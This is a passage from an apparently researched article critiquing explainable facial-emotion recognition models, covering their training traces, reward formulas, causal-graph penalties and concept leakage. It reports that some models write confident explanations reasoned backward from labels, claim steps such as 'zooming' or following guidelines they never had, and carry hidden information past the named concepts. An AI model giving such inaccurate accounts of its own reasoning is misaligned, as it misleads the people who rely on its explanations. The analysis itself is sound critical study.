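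The traces are also misleading about where their evidence came from. The larger model could choose only boxes on the list of action units, but it had to justify each choice by its visual impression alone, as if it had not seen the list. It also had to describe what it saw after "zooming" in, but the finished TAG model doesn't zoom. It encodes the whole image once and writes the coordinates as ordinary text, so a sentence such as "I then inspect the mouth corner region" doesn't describe a separate look at the image.

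In the first stage of training, the smaller model learns to reproduce the traces by minimizing

L = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, image)

where wₜ is the next piece of text and p is the probability the model gives it. The sum is small when the model finds every piece of the trace likely. A coordinate, the name of an action unit and the word "indicate" that connects the unit to sadness all count in the same way. The model therefore learns the inference along with the observation, and nothing in the formula marks the inference as more doubtful.

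To train UniFER, Zhang and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each image, its label and a short rule for that emotion, and had it reason backward from the label to an explanation. They kept 229,394 of the resulting traces. The rule for anger mentions frowning, wide-open eyes and mouth corners pulled downward. The last of these, AU15, is in none of the five published lists for anger compared earlier. Once trained, UniFER can write as if it had been given the rules. In one published example, it checks a face against "the provided guidelines" one by one, although the question contained only the picture and a list of emotions.

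### Dictated answers and forbidden words

Facial-R1 needed fewer traces at the start. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, wrote 300 from a prompt that defines 30 action units and includes one sample trace to imitate. The sample describes a face with AU10 (a raised upper lip), AU17 (a raised chin) and AU22 (funnelled lips). It links these to disdain, defiance and tension, and concludes that the person is angry. Of the three units, only AU17 appears in any of the five lists for anger. *Facial-R1* also includes a table of possible emotions for each unit, which lists disgust for AU10 and nothing for AU22, so by that table disgust would have been the better answer.

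After a round of training on rewards, the developers used their own model to write more traces. This time, the prompt contained the correct action units and the correct emotion, and the model had to arrive at both. A program checked each trace for the units, the emotion and the layout. It returned faulty traces to the model with a list of errors to correct, until they passed or the attempts ran out. This produced 17,737 training examples and 1,688 test examples. Experts inspected the test examples, including the logic of the reasoning, but only the program screened the training examples.

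The movements and the emotion are both fixed, so the model can invent only the connection between them. It cannot output that the movements are poor evidence for the emotion, because the program would reject any answer other than that emotion.

In the paper's sample traces, similar sets of action units are easily interpreted in different ways. One face, labelled neutral, has AU1, AU2, AU4, AU5, AU7 and AU24. That includes three of the four units in the EMFACS prototype for anger and three of the four in Darwin's list. In its trace, the lowered brow is interpreted as focus or puzzlement, the tightened eyelids as concentration and the pressed lips as restraint, and the conclusion is neutral. Another face has exactly the EMFACS units for anger (AU4, AU5, AU7 and AU23). In its trace, they are interpreted as tension and frustration, and the conclusion is anger. Neutral may well be the right label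 for the first face, since people who are concentrating can look like that. But the action units alone don't determine whether that face is neutral or angry, so the conclusion must have depended on something else about the image or on the label itself.

Facial-R1 also forbade "negative or uncertain expressions", with "no", "not", "without" and "maybe" as examples. The reason may have been practical, since a program that collects action units from a text could easily mistake "no AU12" for a report that AU12 is present. But missing movements are often the best evidence against an emotion. A careful coder might write of the woman in the photograph that AU4 and AU24 are present but AU5 and AU7 are not, so she may only be concentrating. The rule excludes both the note about missing movements and the tentative conclusion drawn from it.

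The models didn't follow the rule completely. The published traces contain phrases such as "may imply" and "can suggest", and the one for the neutral face includes the word "not". However, most of the hedges apply to single movements, and several traces still end with the claim that the units form a clear picture of the emotion.

TAG's developers removed doubt without a list of forbidden words. They screened out ambiguous faces before anyone had written about them, and their elimination procedure discarded every argument for a label other than the dataset's. Each face the model trains on therefore comes with one label and one confident argument for it. But AffectNet's annotators often disagree, so for many of these images a second annotator would have picked a different emotion. One possible remedy is to keep the discarded arguments as a partial record of what else the face might show.

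### What the rewards check

In the second stage of training, TAG writes eight answers for each image, and a program gives each answer a score R. It then computes

A = (R − mean of the eight scores) / standard deviation of the eight scores

and adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive A become more likely and the others less likely. Further terms in the formula limit how far the model can move at once. The score itself is

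R = R_AU + R_ans + R_fmt

R_ans is 1 if the answer matches the dataset's label and 0 otherwise. R_fmt is a small bonus for the correct layout. R_AU depends on how well the boxes in the trace overlap with those from the detector. For two boxes, the overlap is

IoU = area that both boxes cover / area that at least one of them covers

which is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't touch. The program compares each of the model's boxes with whichever detector box it overlaps most. If the trace has k boxes and the detector found n, the reward is

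R_AU = average of the m highest overlaps, where m is the smaller of n and k

In an example from Lin and colleagues, the detector's box for AU4 extends from 153 to 242 across the image and from 115 to 188 down it. If the model draws a box of the same size but 20 units too far to one side, the boxes share 5,037 of the 7,957 square units they cover together, an overlap of 0.63.

The same example gives AU9, a wrinkled nose, the same box as AU4. A trace with a box there therefore gets the same R_AU whether its reasoning goes from a lowered brow to anger or from a wrinkled nose to disgust. Lin and colleagues deliberately ignored the units' names to reduce the effect of the detector's mistakes. Their formula also allows several of the model's boxes to match one detector box, so a trace could get the maximum score by repeating a single good box three times.

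R_AU therefore measures whether the model has pointed to a part of the face where something is moving, not which movement the trace names or whether that movement is a sign of the emotion. For example, two traces in the paper cite AU14, a tightening that dimples the corner of the mouth. In one, AU14, AU4 and AU17 together "indicate a dominant emotion of sadness". In the other, the model starts with a neutral impression, then mentions AU17 and AU14, describes AU14 as common in mild smiles and changes its answer to happiness.

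A movement can reasonably contribute to different expressions depending on what accompanies it, and only the sad face has AU4. But the happy face is strange by the codebook's own standards, because neither AU6 nor AU12, the two units in the EMFACS prototype for happiness, appears in its trace. Yet the trace includes the description "gently pulled upward" for the corners of the lips, which is what AU12 does. One sample trace in *Facial-R1* uses AU14 on one side of the mouth as a hallmark of contempt, so the two papers together use AU14 as evidence for three emotions.

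Facial-R1's reward for action units is stricter because it does depend on the names. It uses the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the units in the trace that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct units that the trace includes. One published trace, for a frightened face, lists all seven correct units and adds AU6, raised cheeks, which wasn't there. Precision is therefore 7/8, recall is 1 and the reward would be 0.93. The trace also includes an explanation of AU6, that raised cheeks may add to a tense expression. In the trace for happiness, the same unit is interpreted as a sign of a smile.

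An F1 score on unit numbers doesn't measure whether the trace describes those units correctly. The trace for the angry face describes AU23 as lips pressed together, although the developers' prompt defines AU23 as a lip tightener and AU24 as the lip pressor. The trace would still have received full credit for AU23 because the number was correct.

The reward for the emotion label only compares the answer with the dataset, although the developers say it keeps the label consistent with the action units. A trace that goes from a smile to anger therefore gets the full point if the dataset's label is anger. Neither system has a reward for the sentence that connects the movements to the emotion. These rewards also don't apply directly to the model's internal variables, although other developers train such variables to follow a causal graph from movements to emotions.

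The reward for the label still influences that sentence indirectly. Suppose a model writes eight answers about the woman in the photograph, all with the correct layout and the same score for action units. Two answers give the label "anger" and six give "neutral". If the dataset's label is anger, A is about 1.7 for the two anger answers and about −0.6 for the others. Training then makes the whole text of the anger answers more likely, including the claim that her lowered brow shows anger. If the annotator had chosen neutral, training would have favoured the claim that her lowered brow shows concentration, even though the action units and the program's check of them would have been the same.

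### What the gains in accuracy show

Both systems became much better at predicting the crowd workers' labels in RAF-DB, a dataset of everyday face photographs. Lin and colleagues measured the effect of each stage of TAG's training and the average overlap between TAG's boxes and the detector's.

| Training | Accuracy on RAF-DB | Overlap (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.75% | – |
| Traces | 89.02% | 46.73 |
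| Traces, then rewards for label and layout | 90.22% | 43.46 |
| Traces, then all three rewards | 92.80% | 60.24 |

The third row is the best evidence for the developers' case. Rewarding only the label and layout made the model more accurate but worse at locating the movements it wrote about, a problem that could not be seen from accuracy alone. With R_AU, both figures improved. The model's boxes also overlapped well (61.78) with those from OpenFace, a program not used in the training, so the model had learned more than to imitate one detector. When Lin and colleagues rewarded the names of the units instead of their locations, accuracy was almost the same at 92.31%, but the overlap with OpenFace fell to 56.46.

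Facial-R1 removed one reward at a time and stopped each training run after 600 steps to save computing time. Removing the reward for action units lowered accuracy on RAF-DB from 85.7% to 76.9%, and lowered the F1 score for recognizing the units on another dataset from 60.4 to 43.1. The fully trained model reached 92.1% on RAF-DB, so the short runs may mainly show that the reward speeds up learning. TAG gained only 2.6 points from its own reward at the end of training.

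Classifiers can also reach this accuracy without the codebook. POSTER, an older classifier that gives no explanations, reached 92.05% on RAF-DB and did slightly better than TAG on the other two datasets, although Lin and colleagues write that TAG surpasses all such specialized methods. *Facial-R1* reports that FMAE, another classifier without explanations, reached 93.4% on RAF-DB. The explanations don't seem to lower or raise accuracy much.

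UniFER reached 88.72% on RAF-DB without any reward for action units, 0.3 points below the 89.02% that TAG reached after training on traces alone. This is the fairest comparison because each is a single model for all datasets, whereas Lin and colleagues tuned the version of TAG that scored 92.80% on RAF-DB. TAG's traces name and locate action units, while UniFER's describe the face in ordinary words and follow a rule for each emotion. On AffectNet, TAG scored 50.00% and UniFER 48.50%, but TAG's test left out contempt, which nearly all the models that Zhang and colleagues tested recognized very poorly.

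The codebook's share of the gain from traces is less clear. When Lin and colleagues deleted the boxes from the traces, accuracy on RAF-DB was still 86.99%, so about 30 of the 32 points gained came from the remaining text and the labels. A model trained on the same images with only the labels would show how much the text contributes, but none of these comparisons includes one.

Two experts in facial coding and three other evaluators also preferred TAG's answers to those of the untrained Qwen model, choosing TAG's 66% of the time and Qwen's 13% of the time. However, they had to consider whether the label was correct, and TAG was right far more often. OpenAI's GPT-5 rated TAG's traces 4.82 out of 5 for anatomical precision, compared with 2.10 for the untrained model's. These ratings show that TAG uses the vocabulary of facial coding well. An evaluator who already believes that AU4 is a sign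 of anger will also find a trace more plausible if it treats AU4 that way.

Facial-R1's test of reasoning has a similar problem. It measures how closely a model's wording resembles a reference trace, and those traces come from earlier versions of Facial-R1. Facial-R1 scored 37.3 and the larger GPT-4o scored 32.3, but some of that difference is probably due to the style Facial-R1 shares with the traces.

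The gains do show that attention to facial movements helps a model predict what annotators will say. This fits Snoek and colleagues' results for the published lists, but it does not show that the codebook is true. If annotators believed that a lowered brow was a sign of dishonesty and labelled thousands of photographs accordingly, rewarding a model for detecting AU4 (a lowered brow) would make it better at predicting the label "dishonest", including on new photographs. The model could also put a box around the brow in every case, but the annotators' theory would still be false.

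The size of an accuracy gain doesn't show whether the codebook is true. In Facial-R1's short runs, removing the reward for answer layout lowered accuracy on RAF-DB by 14.1 points, compared with 8.8 points for removing the reward for action units. Layout has nothing to do with emotions, but a reward can raise accuracy just by making the rest of the training work better.

An experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests that much of what the second stage teaches is specific to a dataset. They took the model trained on traces, applied the rewards using only FERPlus images and tested it on all three datasets. Accuracy rose by 10.49 points on FERPlus but by only 0.48 on RAF-DB and 0.51 on AffectNet. Some of the difference may come from the images, since those in FERPlus are small and grey. But the facial muscles, action units and emotion words were the same across all three datasets. If the model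 had mainly learned how movements reveal emotions, more of the improvement should have carried over to the other two.

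## What a model does when the structure it is given is wrong

Training does not reward TAG or Facial-R1 for the sentence that infers anger from a lowered brow, so their answers need not depend on the facial movements they describe. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*, by Van Thong Huynh and colleagues (June 2026), describes a model called FACR that is trained to make its answers depend on those movements. FACR has one latent for each action unit and computes the emotion from those latents. Its developers supply a graph, which for most purposes is a list of the action units that count as causes of each emotion. During training, they penalize the model if its answer doesn't depend on the listed units, or if it depends on others.

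An explanation is faithful if it names what drives the answer. Huynh and colleagues trained FACR on several graphs, including one they deliberately scrambled, so their experiments can separate whether an explanation is faithful to a codebook from whether the codebook is true.

### How the penalties work

An encoder turns the image of a face into a number z between 0 and 1 for each action unit. Labels for the action units push z₁₂, for example, towards 1 when the lip corners are raised (AU12). A second part of the model computes a score for each emotion from these numbers. To intervene on a unit, the developers set its latent to zero, leave the others alone and compute the scores again. The effect on an emotion is

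Δ = score before the intervention − score after it

If the graph lists the unit as a cause of that emotion, the sensitivity loss is

max(0, γ − s × Δ)

where s is +1 for a unit that should support the emotion and −1 for one that should count against it, and γ is the smallest effect that avoids a penalty. If the graph doesn't list the unit, the invariance loss is Δ². The model's total penalty is a weighted sum of the averages of these two losses, added to the usual losses for wrong emotions and wrong action units.

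Suppose a graph lists AU6 and AU12 for happiness, and a smiling face scores 2.0 for happiness and −1.0 for anger, with γ set to 1 (all figures are invented). Setting z₁₂ to zero lowers the happiness score to 1.4 and raises the anger score to −0.5. The happiness score dropped by only 0.6, so the sensitivity loss is 0.4. The anger score should not have changed, because the graph doesn't list AU12 for anger, so the invariance loss is 0.5², or 0.25. Training then adjusts the weights so that disabling AU12 lowers the happiness score more and affects the anger score less.

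The invariance loss discourages the model from treating a smile as evidence against anger, as a sensible coder might, unless the graph includes a negative link between them. Neither loss depends on whether a link is true. If the graph listed pulled-down lip corners under happiness, the losses would push the model to use them as evidence of happiness. An earlier system, *CausalAffect* (2025), used a similar pair of losses to refine a graph of facial movements, but it doesn't write explanations.

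### A label made from action units

Nobody can be sure of the right graph for an emotion, so Huynh and colleagues began with pain, for which they could use a formula. The Prkachin and Solomon Pain Intensity score (PSPI) combines the intensities of six action units in one frame of video:

PSPI = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43

(AU43 is closed eyes.) They used 48,398 frames of 25 people from an archive of patients with shoulder pain, and counted a frame as painful if its PSPI was above zero, which was true of 17.3% of the frames. They tested the model on each patient in turn after training it on the other 24. They ran the experiment three times from different random starting points, or seeds, and did the same for a model without the two new losses.

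| | With the losses | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the pain formula | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Sensitivity | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Invariance | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| AUC | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Agreement is the overlap between the units the answer depends on and the six units in the formula. Sensitivity and invariance are the shares of interventions that had the intended result. AUC, which Snoek and colleagues call AUROC, measures here how well painful frames are distinguished from the rest. One patient had no painful frames, so the agreement and AUC figures cover 24 people.

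The losses clearly changed what the model relied on, and the gain in agreement is far too large to be chance (p = 0.00002). The fall in AUC is probably real too (p = 0.021). Accuracy was 82% with the losses and 83% without, but accuracy is of little use here because always answering "no pain" would be right on nearly 83% of the frames.

Without the losses, the model's answers rarely depended on the latents named after those six units. The label is computed from the units, so a model can hardly predict it well without information about them. That information may have reached the answer through other latents, a problem known as leakage. Either way, a model doesn't necessarily use a codebook's categories as intended, even when the codebook defines the label.

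The graph for pain is also simpler than the formula. If AU6 has an intensity of 3 and AU7 an intensity of 2, disabling AU7 leaves the PSPI unchanged, because only the larger of the two counts. Disabling AU4 wouldn't change the label either, because AU6 alone keeps the PSPI above zero. The sensitivity loss still requires that disabling any one of the six units lower the model's score for pain. A program that computed the label perfectly could therefore fail this requirement, because the graph shows which units are in the formula but not how they combine.

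A bigger limitation is that the graph and the label both come from PSPI. High agreement means that the model relies on the units that define the label, whether or not those units have much to do with pain. A broad smile with AU6 at intensity 2 has a PSPI of at least 2, so the frame counts as painful. So does any frame of the woman with the lowered brow and pressed lips. *Automatic vs. Human Recognition of Pain Intensity from Facial Expression* (Othman, Werner and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier researchers advised against PSPI partly because it labels many happy or disgusted faces as painful. PSPI can also be zero for people who are in pain but don't show it. *Using AI to Detect Pain through Facial Expressions*, a review, gives the example of people with Parkinson's disease, who may not make the movements that the formula measures.

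The review also notes that many studies have found a significant relationship between facial expressions of pain and patients' own reports. But the relationship is loose. In *ReMiX-MAE*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite a correlation of 0.36 to 0.37 between PSPI and self-reported pain, so the formula accounts for about 13% of the variation in what patients say. They also filmed 36 patients with chronic pain before and after treatment. One patient's rating fell from 9 to 1 on a ten-point scale, but their face changed only subtly.

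The shoulder archive includes patients' own ratings for each video, and Bi and colleagues used these ratings instead of PSPI as the correct answers. Huynh and colleagues could have used them to test whether a model that follows the formula more closely also predicts what patients feel more accurately. As they acknowledge, their experiment tests only whether training can make a model follow a given structure.

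### Scrambling the graph

For emotions, Huynh and colleagues trained FACR on photographs from AffectNet and tested it on videos of spontaneous expressions from Aff-Wild2. The model had to label each expression as neutral or as one of the six basic emotions. Agreement with the graph now meant the share of an emotion's listed units that the answer depended on. It was 0.50 without the two losses and 0.84 with them.

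The developers then shuffled the lists among the emotions, so that happiness might receive the lowered brow and tightened eyelids that belong to anger. A model trained on the scrambled graph had an agreement of 0.71 with that graph and 0.44 with the original. Its macro-F1, the average F1 score across emotions, was 0.24, compared with 0.22 for the model trained on the original graph.

The scrambled model's explanations are largely faithful, because its answers do depend on many of the units in the shuffled lists. Someone who tested the model by disabling one unit at a time would confirm the explanations, even though they are nonsense as an account of faces. The problem did not show up in the recognition scores either.

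However, equal recognition is weak evidence, because neither model was good at the task. Guessing among seven equally common classes would give a macro-F1 of about 0.14. *A Two-Stage Dual-Modality Model for Facial Emotional Expression Recognition* (2026) reports that the best team in a March 2026 competition on Aff-Wild2 scored 0.391, and the baseline was 0.225. The competition had an eighth class, so the comparison is rough, but FACR was near the baseline with either graph. A graph that steers a model away from using smiles does little harm if the model already recognizes them badly, but it might make a better model much worse.

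The experiment also used only three seeds. With the original graph, macro-F1 had a standard deviation of 0.033 across runs, more than the difference between the two models. Even if one model had scored higher in all three paired runs, the probability of that happening by chance would be 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. The experiment therefore can't show that the scrambled graph did no harm. The finding that the model follows whichever graph it is given is more secure, because the difference in agreement, 0.71 against 0.44, is much larger than the variation between runs.

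Biologists have run the same kind of control more thoroughly. Some neural networks for predicting disease have connections that follow known pathways, which are groups of genes that work together. *Sparsity is All You Need* (Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues, 2025) replaced the pathways in 15 such models with random groupings that kept the same number of connections, and ran each version 20 times. The random versions did as well as the originals for 12 models and better for three. For five of the models, the paper also tested 30 different randomizations to check that the results didn't depend on a lucky one.

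Caranzano and colleagues attribute the benefit to having few connections, which makes a network simpler to train, and think it hardly matters which connections they are. Something similar may have happened with FACR. Its macro-F1 was 0.18 without the losses and higher with every graph, including the scrambled one (0.24), though three seeds are too few to be sure of the difference. Caranzano and colleagues also found that sensible-looking results are poor evidence for the pathways. In one cancer model, 21 of the 100 most important features had a known link to tumours, compared with 20 in the randomized version.

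Written reasoning can also be wrong without lowering accuracy. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of a standard search algorithm and the correct path. For a second set of models, they swapped the traces between examples, so that each trace described the search of a different maze. The models trained on correct traces solved 80% of one type of maze and 56% of another, while those trained on swapped traces solved 83% and 89%. Models trained without traces solved 10% of the first type. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, according to a program that checked every step.

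Accuracy fell when Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only a small share of the traces, and recovered as the share grew. They suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. If that also holds for facial coding, a codebook that is right about happiness and wrong about fear might lower accuracy more than one that is wrong throughout, which would make the partly wrong codebook easier to notice. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the analogy is imperfect, because a swapped trace is irrelevant to its maze, whereas a bad codebook gives a false account of the face in the picture. Still, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) extends the warning to grade-school mathematics and concludes that accuracy may reveal little about whether the reasoning behind an answer is correct.

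FACR follows a scrambled graph because training penalizes it until it does. A codebook in a prompt influences a model much less. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) gave four open language models a codebook for classifying political events in news reports, then swapped the category names. For example, the definition of a protest was now labeled "mobilize", so "mobilize" was the correct answer for a hunger strike. The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.19, depending on the prompting method, although most of these methods had an accuracy of just over 0.6 with the original codebook.

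The models often gave the original name when they reasoned step by step. But the instructions and definitions still contained some of the old names, so the models may have been responding to a contradictory prompt. The models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The comparison suggests that a model's existing associations may correct a bad codebook when it is only in the prompt, but that developers who train on a bad codebook can't count on this.

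### The graph from noisy labels and the graph from experts

The original emotion graph also had faults. Huynh and colleagues derived it statistically from FABA-Instruct, a dataset introduced in *Facial Affective Behavior Analysis with Instruction Tuning* (Li, Dao and colleagues, 2024). Li and colleagues built the dataset by prompting OpenAI's GPT-4V to describe AffectNet photographs. It has action-unit descriptions for about 15,800 training images, but only the descriptions of the test images were corrected by hand. Many descriptions also mention the emotion that a movement is supposed to indicate. GPT-4V may sometimes have included a movement because it fitted the emotion, in which case the graph would partly reflect GPT-4V's learned associations between movements and emotions.

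FACR's developers measured what share of the units behind its answers were present in the faces, according to Aff-Wild2's annotations. With the graph from noisy labels, the share was 0.24, about the same as without the two losses (0.27). With the EMFACS prototypes instead, it rose to 0.59, while macro-F1 stayed at about 0.21. The three EMFACS runs all scored between 0.575 and 0.594, so the rise wasn't due to a lucky seed. The developers conclude that the quality of the graph limits how well a faithful explanation can match reality.

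That is surely right, but the rise from 0.24 to 0.59 overstates the effect of following a better graph. The comparison model for EMFACS already scored 0.50, even though it was trained without the two losses and the graph should therefore have had no influence on what it learned. It probably scored that high because of how the developers calculate the score. They count as many units for each emotion as the graph lists, and EMFACS lists only two for happiness, both common on smiling faces. Training the model to follow EMFACS raised the score by 0.09.

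The developers also compared FACR with EmoLA, a model by Li and colleagues trained on FABA-Instruct to name emotions and action units in free text. EmoLA names an average of 4.5 units per frame. Of the units it names, 51% are present, compared with 59% for FACR, but it finds 52% of the units that are present, compared with FACR's 37%. FACR with EMFACS covers 74% of the units listed for an emotion, and EmoLA covers 63%, although it wasn't trained to follow that graph. EmoLA doesn't have a separate latent for each action unit, so the developers couldn't disable one and see whether the answer changed.

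| Emotion | Frames | FACR's units present | EmoLA's units present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 2,883 | 78% | 66% |
| Surprise | 552 | 54% | 41% |
| Sadness | 478 | 30% | 30% |
| Anger | 400 | 55% | 33% |
| Disgust | 187 | 8% | 24% |
| Fear | 24 | 10% | 15% |

Huynh and colleagues write that FACR leads for every emotion, but in their own figures EmoLA is ahead on disgust and fear and level on sadness. Happy faces make up 64% of the frames, which raises both models' overall scores. If each emotion counted equally, FACR would score 39% and EmoLA 35%. FACR would have been far behind EmoLA if it had used the graph from noisy labels.

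The annotations may explain some of the low figures. Aff-Wild2 covers only twelve action units, as *Solution for 8th Competition on Affective & Behavior Analysis in-the-wild* (2025) notes, so a movement outside those twelve can't count as present even if it is plainly visible. In two of the published examples, for anger and surprise, FACR's answer depends on AU5, a raised upper eyelid, which isn't one of the twelve. Either the eyelid wasn't raised and the model used AU5 because the prototype includes it, or the eyelid was raised and nobody coded for it.

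The developers call the EMFACS graph "verified" and treat it as the counterpart of the pain formula. But the pain formula matches its label by definition, while the link between the EMFACS movements and emotions is disputed. Experts' lists can differ even within one manual. Snoek and colleagues took six alternative combinations for anger from Ekman and Friesen's 1978 manual. One is AU4 with either AU5 or AU7, and another is AU17 with AU24, so two faces could both match the manual's description of anger without sharing a movement.

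The test can't settle the dispute because it checks only whether the movements appear on the face. The 59% result is evidence that faces with a given emotion label often show the movements on the experts' list, but not that the people in the videos felt that emotion.

### From latents to sentences

FACR's "explanation" had been a set of latents. To turn it into sentences, Huynh and colleagues added a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and trained it to name the active units. When they disabled a unit that the graph listed as a cause, the text stopped naming it only 6% of the time. The language model had learned which units usually appear together and with which emotion, so it kept naming them regardless of what the latents contained.

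They fixed this with a gate. Whenever the language model is about to choose its next word, the gate adds

β × min(z − ½, 0)

to the score of each action unit's name. If the unit's latent is above ½, this is zero and nothing changes. If someone has disabled the unit, z is 0 and the name's score falls by β/2. With a β of 20, chosen here for illustration, the odds of the name appearing would shrink by a factor of about 22,000.

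With the gate, disabling a listed unit removed it from the text 62% of the time. The figure isn't higher because the text often hadn't named the unit in the first place. In the opposite test, disabling a unit that the graph marks as irrelevant should have left the relevant ones in place, but did so only 64% of the time. The gate also worked with Google's Gemma 3 1B, although that model more often wrote nothing.

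A language model with no gate and no special training did about as well on a similar test. The developers gave it the active units as text, asked for the emotion, then removed one unit and asked again. Removing a relevant unit changed its answer in line with the graph 57% of the time, and removing an irrelevant one left the answer the same 72% of the time. The model had presumably learned the usual associations between movements and emotions from its training text. The developers point out that FACR has the advantage of tying its explanation to the image through latents that anyone with access to the model can disable.

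The gate controls which units appear in the text, but the rest of the sentence follows a template, and the emotion comes directly from the classifier. A typical explanation reads "the face shows AU26, AU12, and AU24; these are characteristic of happiness". All seven lists that Snoek and colleagues tested include raised lip corners (AU12) for happiness, and some include a dropped jaw (AU26), but none includes AU24, the pressed lips of the woman in the photograph.

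## How models carry information past the expert categories

FACR's answers depended on the named action units only because its developers penalized answers that didn't. Designers of concept bottleneck models try to get the same dependence from the model's structure alone. Such a model first computes a value for each named concept, such as a lowered brow, and then computes its answer from those values without using the image again. This should make its reasoning easy to check. A user who notices a wrong value can correct it, which should improve the answer.

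Developers need two kinds of labels for each image, one for the concepts and one for the answer. They often train both steps together by minimizing

L = λ × concept error + answer error

where λ sets how much the concepts count. This works well if the concepts cover everything the answer depends on. If they don't, the answer error stays high however accurate the concepts are, and the model can reduce it only by storing other information about the image in the concept values. This is leakage.

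### A scowl that means two things

Suppose half of the faces in a dataset scowl. Half of the scowling people are angry, the rest are concentrating, and nobody else is angry. The model has to predict who is angry, and its only concept is whether a face scowls. Someone who knew only whether each face scowls could be right about every face without a scowl and half of the scowling faces, or 75% of the dataset.

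Now suppose the model gives a value of 0 to faces without a scowl, 0.9 to angry scowls and 0.6 to concentrating ones, perhaps because the angry people have also raised their upper eyelids. If its second step answers "angry" for any value above 0.75, it is right every time. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure leakage by this surplus accuracy:

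Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best accuracy possible from the true concepts, 0)

Here, Λ is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The concept also looks perfect on the usual test, because that test counts any value above 0.5 as a scowl.

But the value no longer measures only whether a face scowls. Suppose the woman with the lowered brow and pressed lips is concentrating. The model gives her a value of 0.6 and correctly answers that she isn't angry. A user who can see her scowl might raise the value to 1, and the model would then call her angry. If the user did this for every scowling face, accuracy would fall from 100% to 75%.

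Training favours the leak because it can lower the total error. With the usual logarithmic measure of error and a second step with a sharp cutoff at 0.75, scores of 0.9 and 0.6 add about 0.15 to the average concept error but remove about 0.35 of answer error. The leak therefore lowers the total whenever λ is below about 2.25. At a higher λ, these scores would raise the total, but scores of 0.99 and 0.95 would separate the two groups just as well and add only 0.015 to the concept error. Stronger supervision of the concepts can shrink the difference between the two scowls' scores without removing it.

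### Measuring what the concepts carry

Information can leak into a concept value from two places. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define task leakage as information about the answer that the true concept doesn't contain. For a concept with true value c and learned value ĉ, and an answer y, it is

task leakage = max(0, I(ĉ; y)/H(y) − I(c; y)/H(y))

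H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the toy case, the true concept removes 38% of the uncertainty about anger and the learned value removes all of it, so task leakage is 0.62.

Inter-concept leakage occurs when the learned value for one concept carries extra information about other concepts. For example, the value for a lowered brow might rise when the lips are pressed, by more than the actual co-occurrence of the two movements explains. The score compares how well two learned values predict each other with how well the two true concepts predict each other. This leakage can give the model a backup source of information when it detects one of the movements badly.

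Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, illustrate both problems with a dataset of celebrity photographs. A model that has to tell men from women might store the name of a basketball team in its value for "young", which would be task leakage. Its value for "bangs" might also depend on hair colour. When the researchers used models that accept images and text to supply the concept labels, they found that a concept's accuracy was not strongly correlated with its quality on measures such as leakage.

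Surplus accuracy is the easiest of these measures to understand, but it misses a lot. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, for which the true concepts fully determine the answer. Both models got every concept and every answer right. When the researchers replaced the learned concept values with the true ones, one model's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points, while the other's stayed the same. Λ would be 0 for both models because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

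In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore measure how much the learned values add to what the true concepts already reveal about the answer. They train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the learned values, then compare the uncertainty of their predictions. For the toy case, this measure gives half a bit per face. On artificial data, the estimates mostly followed the amount of leakage the researchers had built in, although a few were negative, which is impossible for a real quantity of information.

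### What happens when the concepts fall short

Parisini and colleagues tested how gaps in a codebook affect leakage by removing a large share of the concepts from five datasets, including photographs of birds and of skin lesions. The best accuracy possible from the true concepts fell from about 100% to between 66% and 84%. They trained models on each dataset with weak, medium and strong supervision of the concepts. Leakage was higher with the incomplete set in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and supervision level.

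A complete set of concepts can also leak if the second step is too simple. Many developers use a linear layer, which adds a fixed amount to the score for each concept and is easy to read. It can't represent a rule under which a movement counts towards anger in one combination and against it in another. When Parisini and colleagues tested models with a linear layer on a task that needed such combinations, leakage rose in 7 of 9 classes, all of them on artificial data. The models had distorted their concept values to make up for the missing rule. As the toy case would suggest, strong supervision generally didn't prevent the extra leakage in either experiment.

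Kalampalikis and colleagues tested models that had to identify ten types of clothing in pictures using eight broad categories. One category, "tops", covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. The true categories allow at most 60% accuracy, but an ordinary concept bottleneck model reached 91%, so Λ was 0.31. When the researchers replaced the model's predicted categories with the true ones, accuracy fell to about 60%.

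They then restricted which categories each item could depend on. A T-shirt, for instance, could depend only on "tops". Accuracy fell to 57% and Λ to 0, even though the values could still vary between 0 and 1. This result is encouraging, but restricting the links may not work everywhere. In the toy case, a single permitted link from "scowl" to "angry" carries all of the extra information.

Another set of models predicted whether a person was smiling from seven facial attributes, such as high cheekbones and narrow eyes. Predictions based on the true attributes can be at most 85% accurate, and the models that used only the attributes reached 77% to 81%. None exceeded that limit, so Λ was 0 for all of them. They may still have leaked information, because mistakes in predicting the attributes could have lowered accuracy enough to hide the gain from leakage.

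### Was there ever a bottleneck?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage is an expected result of this kind of training. The concept error only ensures that a user can recover the concept from its variable, so the variable could encode the entire image and still satisfy the training objective.

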